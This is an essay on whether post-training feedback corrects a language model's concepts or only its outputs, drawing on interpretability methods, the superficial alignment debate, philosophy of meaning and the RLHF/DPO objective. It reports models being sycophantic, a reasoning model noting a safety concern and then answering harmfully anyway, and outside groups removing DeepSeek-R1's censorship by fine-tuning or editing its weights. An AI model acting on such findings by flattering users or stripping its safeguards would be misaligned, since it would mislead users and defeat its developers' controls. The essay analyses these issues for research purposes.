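# Whether post-training feedback corrects a language model's concepts or only its outputs

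## What post-training is, and four things it could change

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. In post-training, people or other AI models write and judge answers, and developers use these examples and judgements to adjust the network until it answers questions, follows instructions and mostly avoids unwanted behavior.

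Post-training changes what models write, and the dispute is over what else it changes. Suppose a developer uses feedback to stop a model from insulting people. The training might change what the model treats as an insult, or it might change only the wording of the model's replies. In the second case, the model could still insult people in ways that no rater saw.

### From predicting text to answering questions

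Pre-training typically uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens of text, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. It produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also names Bush, but it responds as if to a question, giving the dates of his two terms and then stopping.

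A base model's training data also includes many insults. Given the start of a hostile comment thread, the model may well continue with a hostile reply, because replies in such threads tend to be hostile.

The classic way of changing this comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This first step is called supervised fine-tuning. In the insult case, a contractor would answer an abusive message civilly, and the model would learn to respond the same way. The training examples would include civil answers but no insults marked as wrong.

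Preference feedback supplies the missing contrast by having people compare answers. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers the contractors would prefer. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights (its billions of stored numbers) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert describes the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Training the reward model and then using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

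The score covers a whole answer. If an insulting answer loses to a civil one, the comparison does not show which of their many differences decided the result. It could have been the insult, a swear word, or the length.

The method worked well by its developers' chosen measure. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful. But Ouyang and colleagues said they had matched the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general.

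*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code and the result serves as the reward. No program can check an insult like that, so models still learn about insults mainly from demonstrations and preferences. Lambert notes that much of the feedback that people used to give now comes from AI models.

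Post-training recipes have also grown. Tülu 3 used roughly a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then teaching one final model to match them. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. A finding about one stage of such a pipeline may not hold for the other stages.

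After training stops, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A user who scolds a chatbot for rudeness changes the text it is working from, and perhaps a memory file that the product keeps, but not the weights.

### Tools for looking inside

As a text passes through the network, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. These are the model's working state and change with every text, while the weights stay the same.

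Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. A researcher can find a direction for insults by averaging the activations over many insulting replies and subtracting the average over many civil ones. Lambert illustrates the same method with "evil" and non-evil replies.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is an insult. If the probe works on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

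A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at which texts activate a feature and try to name it. One feature might respond to insults and another to sarcasm, but many are hard to name.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. If adding the insult direction makes replies more abusive, the direction has some causal influence, which a probe alone cannot establish. The two kinds of evidence should be kept apart because, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, a part of the network can be active whenever a behaviour occurs yet contribute little to producing it.

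### What having the concept involves

"Concept" here means whatever in a model gives it three abilities: to sort cases into a category, to reason with that category, and to act on it.

Sorting means telling insults from other remarks, including remarks that contain rude words but insult nobody. Reasoning from the category means drawing the right conclusions, such as that the target may be hurt, that an apology may be due, that the same sentence may be affectionate between old friends, and that a witness who repeats an insult in court has not insulted the judge. The third ability is using the category to guide action, so that whether a reply would be an insult affects whether the model writes it.

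These separate easily in people. A bully, for example, usually knows very well what hurts. Similarly, a model might correctly label a sentence as an insult when asked, then write the same sentence when a user sets up a scene of playful banter. Lin uses a similar functional standard for understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Whether a model that meets this standard means anything by "insult" is a question for philosophers of language. Concept fit is how closely the model's category matches, across all three abilities, what the people giving the feedback had in mind.

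### Four results that look alike

Very different changes inside the model could make its rate of insults fall. Wang and colleagues list five possible explanations for any such drop in bad behaviour: training removed a mechanism, built a competing one, rotated the representation behind the behaviour, moved the model away from the states in which the mechanism is active, or weakened the path from those states to the output. For the model trained not to insult people, four results are worth distinguishing.

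The crudest change is word avoidance. The model learns to stop producing certain words that lower its reward. It will also avoid them where they are harmless, such as when answering a question about the history of a slur.

In a disconnection, the model still recognises insults as well as the base model did, but that recognition affects what it writes less. A hostile thread still puts the network into the states that used to lead to abuse, but those states usually no longer do so.

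Training may also move the category's boundary towards the one the raters intended. Perhaps the base model missed condescension and counted friendly teasing as abuse, and training corrected both. If the base model's category already matched what the raters meant, it needed no correction, and training could usefully change only the model's conduct.

Finally, the model may learn a substitute category that the raters happened to approve. Civil answers tend to be warm, so a model could learn to be warm instead of civil. It would then allow contempt in a cheerful tone and withhold blunt criticism that would have helped the user.

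| Result | New wordings | Classification questions | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word avoidance | Insults return once they need none of the penalised words | Answers as good as the base model's | Insult direction intact; steering along it still produces abuse in other words |
| Disconnection | Fewer insults in any wording the old category covered; they may return under unusual prompts or light retraining | Answers as good as the base model's | A probe reads insults as well as before; steering has less effect on output |
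| Moved boundary | Fewer insults, including kinds the base model missed; harmless teasing survives | Answers on borderline cases shift towards the raters' view | Borderline cases change sides in the activations |
| Substitute category | Errors follow the substitute: warm contempt passes, blunt kindness does not | Possibly unchanged, since the old category may survive unused | Output depends on a direction that tracks warmth better than insult |

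Classification questions are the least useful for telling the four results apart, because a model could label every insult correctly under three of them. Testing with new wordings quickly reveals whether a model is only avoiding certain words. Distinguishing a substitute category from a disconnection requires test cases that fit either the original category or the substitute but not both, so the tester has to guess the substitute first. A real model may also show a mixture of results, such as a slightly shifted boundary and a few words it avoids.

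A model needs a concept of an insult to avoid writing one, moderate a forum, translate a quarrel in a novel or explain why a colleague took offence. Erasing the concept would make the model worse at these tasks, and probably at civility too, so its survival should not be counted as a failure of training. The worrying case is when the model also keeps the old route from a hostile setting to a hostile reply, with only a weak block between them. Training can instead build a new route, so that when the model recognises that a sentence would be an insult, it writes something else. A probe for insults would succeed in both models, so its success would not distinguish them.

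Some evidence suggests that the stages of post-training have different effects. Wang and colleagues tracked two faults through controlled training runs: getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy (going along with whatever the user believes). Supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the internal structure behind each fault. Reward-based training mostly kept that structure and changed how often the model entered those states or how strongly they affected its output. If the same holds for insults, reward-based training is more likely than supervised fine-tuning to cause disconnection. But neither fault is much like abuse, so this is a guess.

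### The superficial alignment hypothesis and the reply to it

The dispute took its present form in 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference feedback. Three quarters of these examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

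Zhou and colleagues used this to argue for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training. On this view, alignment only teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users, meaning which of the many styles of text it has already learned. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further, reporting that base models performed strongly when given suitable examples in the prompt, with no tuning of the weights.

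These results show that a good assistant needs little additional data, but not that the data changed the model little, since a few examples could in principle change a category substantially. LIMA's own safety results do not settle the question. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the model wholly or partly declining a toxic or malicious request. After training, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit. It may not have recognised the veiled requests, or it may have recognised them without this affecting its answer. Counting safe answers cannot distinguish these explanations, and 30 prompts give only a rough estimate of how often LIMA responds safely.

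Critics complained that "knowledge" and "superficial" had no fixed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supplied one by asking how much information must be added to a model for it to do a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the complexity of the task as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it has access to the model:

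$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

On this reading, the hypothesis claims that many hard tasks become low in complexity once a pre-trained model is available. This complexity can't be computed exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs and used their lengths as upper bounds. Base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Reaching the best score a base model could manage sometimes took a far longer program, around 6 gigabytes for SmolLM3. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. This suggests that pre-training makes good performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. Part of that shortening may come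 from the post-training data, which included training material for these same tasks.

The restated hypothesis is much clearer, but it still doesn't predict which of the four results post-training will produce. It concerns the size of a change, measured in bits, and a change of very few bits can cut a link, move a boundary or ban a word.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the internals of base models and their fine-tuned versions layer by layer. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, an index of overall similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. This is consistent with a mostly superficial change. But an index computed over whole datasets could easily miss a shift in one category, and the researchers deliberately left out RLHF and DPO.

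Lambert rejects the original hypothesis outright. He argues that a few thousand examples can transform a model's scores on chat benchmarks but not its harder abilities, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of tests. He has more sympathy for the 2026 restatement, which he says matches his own view that post-training draws out what the base model already holds. But he expects that view to hold only for lighter recipes as developers spend more computing power on post-training. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also describes its results as consistent with post-training that selects or sharpens latent skills. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a higher score alone cannot settle the question, because it could come from making existing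 behaviour more reliable or from extending what the model can reach.

Lin disagrees most directly, listing as a misconception the idea that fine-tuning and RLHF are a removable filter on a neutral core. Lin argues that both methods change the same weights that store the model's knowledge and skills, so they produce a different model rather than the original with a filter added. The core was never neutral either, because pre-training text carries the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it, including their ideas of what counts as an insult. Actual filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and developers can remove them without retraining anything.

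Lin is right about where the change is stored, but that doesn't show that the concept itself has changed, because training can disconnect a concept from a model's outputs by editing the same weights that hold it. Lin's own example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose censorship of political topics lies partly in server-side filters and partly in refusals that post-training wrote into the shared weights. Outside groups have since fine-tuned the public weights on factual answers, or edited out the parameters most associated with censorship, and obtained versions that answer the forbidden questions while largely keeping their other abilities. This is what one would expect if much of what post-training had changed was the link between the model's knowledge and its answers.

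## Philosophical arguments about whether feedback fixes a model's meanings

Asking whether training corrected a model's category of insults assumes that there is a fact about which category the model has. Ratings of its answers can't establish that fact on their own, for a reason that has little to do with neural networks.

### Plus, quus and a thousand rated replies

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the classic case in 1982. Imagine a woman who has added many numbers, all of them smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5 if she wanted to go on using "plus" as she always had. Perhaps she has always meant a different function by it, which Kripke named quus:

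$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. She can't show which one she meant by saying that she learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together, because she has only ever counted finitely many heaps and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as well. Kripke argued that her disposition to answer 125 doesn't show it either, because what she will say can differ from what she ought to say, given what she means. People are disposed to make mistakes in long sums, for example, but this doesn't show that they meant a function with those mistakes built in.

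Suppose raters have marked 1,000 replies as insulting or harmless and left 20 others unmarked. There are $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) ways to sort those 20, and each gives a category that agrees with the raters on every marked reply. Most of these categories are as contrived as quus. A few are natural enough to worry about, such as insults in prose or insults to someone who is present. Researchers have produced the problem deliberately by teaching models different values from identical demonstrations.

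Preference feedback, which compares only whole answers, narrows the options even less. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) imagine a reward model that favours certain words whatever they mean in context. A user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that it is probably P. A chatbot trained with this reward model replies "Yes, it's P" if P is right, and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, even though the user suggested P.

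Part of this is the ordinary problem of induction, and testers can make progress on it. A base model has already learned many categories from text, so training is unlikely to produce a break at an arbitrary point like 57. A model is also easier to study than Kripke's adder. With fixed weights and no random sampling, its answer to any given prompt is determined, and anyone who has the weights can check that answer by running the model.

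If a model reliably blocks insults in prose but lets them through in rhyme, it may have made a mistake about insults, or it may have correctly applied a category that excludes rhymes. Even a complete record of its outputs would fit both descriptions. Choosing between them requires a standard of correctness from outside the outputs, and there are two main proposals for where feedback might get one.

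### Functions that training selects

One proposal borrows the standard from biology. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Pumping is therefore their function, and a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. Teleosemantics extends this idea to representation. Some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because evolution kept them for carrying information about edges to the rest of the brain. When an optical illusion makes these neurons fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent.

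Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this account to language models. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, regardless of how people interpret those states, and set two conditions. The states must carry information about those things, and a selection process must have favoured the states because they carry that information.

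The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The people who wrote the training text were dealing with the world, so the text carries traces of it. The connection is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people can talk about enriched uranium, though they have never been near it.

Feedback bears on the second condition. Next-token prediction is, on its face, a purely linguistic task. But suppose judges compare pairs of answers solely by which is more truthful, and a developer then trains the model on their choices with DPO. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training favours internal states because they track the facts, and so gives them the function of tracking the facts. The model will still make things up sometimes, but this doesn't undermine the argument, because a state can fail to perform its function. They limit the clearest version of the claim to domains where the feedback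 did reward accuracy, but they think helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on facts about the world beyond word frequencies, such as whether a reply humiliates its reader.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar conclusion using a different theory, which holds that a representation mirrors the structure of what it represents. In a rat's brain, for instance, cells that respond to neighbouring places are strongly connected. Such correspondences are easy to find, so Williams counts only those that explain a system's success at its task, and so must specify what a language model's task is.

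Whether a false answer counts as a model's error depends on how the model was trained. Pre-training does nothing to discourage a false continuation of a text if it is the most likely one, whereas RLHF selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and that most people haven't heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has made an error if its task is to state the truth, but not if its task is to predict what people write.

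Williams also describes an experiment that could show which structure a given model relies on. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to match either the real pairing of countries with capitals or the pairing most common in text, which might put Australia with Sydney, and see which change improved its answers more. The closest existing study, by Chen and colleagues, pushed models' activations away from the true coordinates of cities, and the models became much worse at naming the cities' countries. But those models had not been trained with RLHF, and the study did not test the pairing from text.

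In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that post-training feedback, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a system represents the world, since base models were already impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's being impressive doesn't settle whether it represents anything, since many simple organisms have states that represent and a complex machine might have none. They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training is sometimes enough for a model to represent the world. A small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed directions in its activations that encoded the board, and altering those directions changed its predictions to suit the altered board.

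The reply to Grindrod works, but it leaves the claim about feedback weaker than it first appears. Feedback can give a state a new function without changing the state much. For example, preference training could leave a direction that already tracked insults unchanged and still give it the function of tracking them.

### Truth, or what the raters believe

Raters reward answers they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the teleosemanticists' requirement of a selection history against them. It argues that a pre-trained model's features represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs that people express in text and annotations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for feeding and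 fleeing, whereas a language model's selection history is connected to the world through human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that the people who supply a model's data and RLHF can easily distort the truths they pass on to it.

A teleosemanticist can answer that there is always some intermediary between a system and what it represents. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which it sees only as patterns on its retina. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, still describes the frog's task as catching flies or nutritious objects, because catching them is what sustained the habit. By the same reasoning, raters' beliefs might be only the means by which facts shape a model.

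The comparison between evolution and feedback fails when the raters are wrong. A frog that swallows a pellet gets no food, so evolution selects against the error. But a model that repeats its raters' misconception gets the same reward as it would for a true statement, because the reward depends on what the raters believe.

The objection is partly right. When a program runs a model's code and rewards it for working, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the code. Insults also differ from capital cities, because what counts as an insult depends heavily on what people take as one. A model that tracked raters' reactions would therefore be close to tracking insults themselves, provided the raters reacted as the targets of the remarks would.

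*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues more optimistically that leading theories of representation support the claim that models represent the world. Its evidence includes probing results and research on models' internal representations of their surroundings. This evidence bears on whether a model's states carry information and whether the model uses it, but it doesn't answer an objection about what the training selected for.

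### The arthritis patient

The other proposal takes the standard from the community of speakers. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years, believes many true things about it, and comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

We would naturally say that the man had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about a private ailment of his own. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There his belief would have been about a different condition, and could have been true. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so the content of his concept depends partly on how other people use the word. This view is called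 social externalism. In its traditional version, the man's deference to experts, meaning his readiness to let them correct him, ties his concept to their usage.

A chatbot might count as deferring in the same way. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and it calls a marker-pen stain a tattoo. The patient corrects it, and it stops. If changing one's usage to match that of better-informed speakers is enough for deference, the chatbot has the ordinary concept of a tattoo, and its first use of the word was an error. It need not have seen skin to have this concept, since people acquire many concepts through words alone. The argument is stronger for a chatbot whose job involves the patient's actual condition than for a base model that only continues text.

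This would answer the quus problem for words. A model that misses insults in rhyme would be wrong about insults, because "insult" in its answers would mean what it means in English. But this also makes it harder to argue that feedback corrects concepts. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis before he saw the doctor, and the doctor corrected only his beliefs about it. Likewise, a model could share the concept of an insult before any rater saw its answers and still sort insults badly. Feedback could still improve concept fit without changing what the word refers to.

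Deference also depends on words, and much of what guides a model's behavior may not correspond to any word. If training has taught a model to be warm instead of civil, the internal direction that controls its replies doesn't come to represent insults just because the model can define "insult" correctly.

### Meaning without intentions, and alien categories

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the idea that a model can borrow meanings this way. They argue that when someone says a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Even borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as other speakers do. In Kripke's example, a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. Although he got the name from other speakers, he doesn't use it to refer to the emperor.

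Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that the necessary intentions can be implicit, but deny that language models have even implicit ones. Training teaches a model which tokens follow which, and on their account fine-tuning with human feedback is further training of the same kind. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment. They say people read meaning into the output, as someone might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence.

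The claim about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the network. Stone and Stojnić describe how later layers compute a different vector for each occurrence of a word, which distinguishes "racket" near "tennis" from "racket" meaning noise. This weakens one of the supporting arguments, but their main reply is that meaning doesn't require such intentions, which they agree chatbots probably lack.

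Stone and Stojnić use examples of human speakers. In one, a doctor points at a room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours", unaware that his watch has stopped and that another patient is now in the room. A nurse who gives that patient her medication two hours later has followed what the doctor said, but not what he had in mind. In another, someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has still produced the word "bat". They conclude that an utterance needs conventional forms with the right causal history and a place in a coherent conversation, but does not need an intention behind it.

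This is the better account of the sentences. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was reading her essays, it answered that it was reading "every word". ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, but calling its answer false assumes that the words had their ordinary meaning. The account is still limited, because Stone and Stojnić set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything, and they describe meaning as a low bar. A sentence about insults can be meaningful whatever category, if any, helped to produce it.

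Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, doubt that an AI system's ordinary English sentences must have their ordinary English meanings. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic logs to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor that covers some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure, and that no human word or description matches. A system that wrote "Lucie is high risk" might be expressing a category like this.

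Training could produce a real counterpart to the sceptic's invented quus, an alien category that agrees with the human one on every rated answer because training selected it for doing so. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the contents of language models may be partly or wholly alien, because their training is so unlike human learning. So feedback could give a model's states meanings without giving them the meanings the raters had in mind.

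Cappelen and Dever themselves offer the best reply, that people could often communicate with such a system anyway. In bridging, people find a human content that plays a corresponding role, much as "I am in pain" can stand in for "ouch". In integration, they adopt the alien category by introducing a new word for it and deferring to the system about where it applies. Integration might work very well for the unexplained deaths, but it would be a strange way to handle insults, because there the raters were supposed to be correcting the model.

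### When the weights stop changing

On the teleosemantic view, meaning that depends on correction does not end when the model is released. A state gets its function from the history of its selection, and that history stays the same after the selection stops.

The view has an even stranger consequence, which is that two models with identical weights can differ in what they represent. Philosophers have long argued over Swampman, a duplicate of a living man that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar language model, whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states represent nothing, because no training selected them. In a second case, a model goes through pre-training only and ends up, by coincidence, with the same weights that another model reached through pre-training and feedback. On this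 view, the first model lacks any content that the second owes to feedback.

The two models would still respond identically to every prompt, and every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, no measurement of a model can show whether feedback gave its states their meanings, because that depends on the model's past. A forum owner who only wants to know which comments a model will flag can ignore this difference between the models.

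A simpler version of the same idea is that a thing is about whatever some process has adjusted it to fit. A street map is about Warsaw, for example, because a cartographer kept correcting it to match the city. The map is still about Warsaw after it is printed and the corrections stop. If the city builds a new street, the map becomes out of date, which couldn't happen if it were no longer about Warsaw.

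This version makes Swampman less puzzling because it raises the question of when the optimizing has to happen. Swampman starts checking his beliefs against his surroundings as soon as he opens his eyes, so his thoughts could soon come to be about things even if they were about nothing at first. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think that brief fine-tuning would begin to give their accidental model content. If the model's weights were fixed from the start, it could never gain content this way, although its activations would still adjust to whatever a user wrote.

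Social externalism puts more weight on the present, because Burge's patient has to be open to correction. A model with fixed weights can accept a correction during a conversation, but it usually starts the next one without it. People with severe amnesia are in a similar position, and we don't conclude that they have lost the concept of arthritis, so accepting a correction at the time seems to be enough for having the concept.

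Fixed weights do prevent a model from keeping up with changes in how other speakers use words. A polite term for a group of people can become offensive within a few years, and a model whose training ended before the change may go on using it. The model would still be applying its category correctly by the standards of the raters who trained it, but insulting people by the standards of its current readers. The current readers' standard is more sensible, since the model is talking to them in their language. The developer can meet that standard only by retraining the model or supplying the new usage in its prompt.

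### Norms that conflict

Having the right concepts doesn't settle what to do when two of them matter at once. Raphaël Millière argues with Coelho Mollo that preference training can tie a model's states to the world, but he thinks it does much less for the model's conduct. His *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that preference training instils shallow dispositions to respond to particular kinds of prompt, and no general capacity to weigh one norm against another.

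Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. For example, a user might ask for a frank opinion of their dreadful first novel. A thoughtful friend would consider how much the writer wants to know, what the criticism could still improve and how badly it would hurt. Millière argues that an ordinary language model has no process for weighing these considerations. On his account, its answer depends on which disposition the wording of the request activates most strongly, so someone who wants a harmful answer can get one by making helpfulness more prominent.

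Millière calls the training shallow in two ways. It makes unwanted abilities harder to reach but leaves them in place, which is why a little further training, sometimes on harmless examples, can bring them back. It also generalises only to prompts that resemble those in the feedback, so developers have to patch each new failure as it appears. People also rely on rules of thumb and can be manipulated through them, especially under time pressure, but they can stop and override their first response.

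Millière tested DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025 that writes out its reasoning before answering, and found that it sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. On his account, real deliberation involves detecting a conflict between norms even in an unfamiliar setting, judging how much each norm matters there, resolving the conflict on principle and then acting on the result. R1 often fell short of this because it didn't act on the result.

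These failures are weak evidence about whether a model's concepts are wrong. If a model's reasoning includes the danger, the model has evidently classified the request correctly, and the weakness lies between that classification and the answer. The failures also don't show that a model can't weigh norms, because it might weigh them badly, as people do. R1 is also nearly two years old, and developers have trained later models much more heavily on reasoning.

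The main dispute is whether deliberation differs in kind from a large set of well-trained dispositions, and experiments can partly test this. A tester could vary the framing of a request and the amount of harm the answer would do, changing one at a time. If Millière is right, the framing should affect the model's answers more than the harm does.

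## What the training objective does and does not constrain

RLHF and DPO have the same mathematical objective, which is to make certain answers more probable and others less. The objective does not constrain how the network produces this change.

### Reward minus drift

*Direct Preference Optimization* states the objective as a search for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

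Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a complete answer, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number the reward model assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its average over the answers the model writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

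One reason for the penalty is that a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Another, from Korbak, Perez and Buckley's *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), is that without the penalty the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution:

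$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as a Bayesian update, with the old model as the prior and the reward $r$ as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to rewards from programs that check answers, since only the source of $r$ differs.

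Suppose that a user posts a hostile message and the model has three possible replies.

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneering | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Curt | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Civil | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With $\beta = 1$, the three products are $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, $0.3 \times 2.718 \approx 0.815$ and $0.2 \times 7.389 \approx 1.478$. Dividing each by their sum, about 2.793, gives the new probabilities. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty on drift, so the civil reply gains more probability.

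The probabilities in the table strike the best possible balance between reward and drift. At $\beta = 1$, they score about 1.03. The unchanged model scores 0.7, which is its average reward with no penalty. A model that is always civil gets a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39.

A fourth reply with an old probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, because the update multiplies the old probability. This rules out few replies, since a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. A reply with a probability of one in a million and a reward of 10 would remain rare at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it would take most of the probability from the other three.

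The training objective depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would leave the new probabilities the same. Preference feedback has the same limitation, because a rater who compares two insulting replies can only mark one as better, and the comparison doesn't record that both were insults.

DPO exploits this by running the solution backwards. Rearranged, it gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete, which leaves a loss that a developer can compute without a reward model:

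$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $s(y)$ is the value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) points out that such a loss specifies only how likely the two answers are relative to each other, and leaves the probability of each underspecified. If the preferred answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss improves, even though most of the probability the two held has moved to answers that nobody compared.

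### Equal scores from different networks

The objective does not refer to activations, so two networks that give every answer the same probability get the same score, even if their concepts differ. Filtering a language model's replies can even reach the optimum without training the model. In the example, a filter could keep all of the frozen reference model's civil drafts, a random 37% of its curt ones and a random 14% of its sneering ones. The remaining replies would be 53% civil, 29% curt and 18% sneering, as the solution requires at $\beta = 1$, but the model would still draft sneering replies as often as before.

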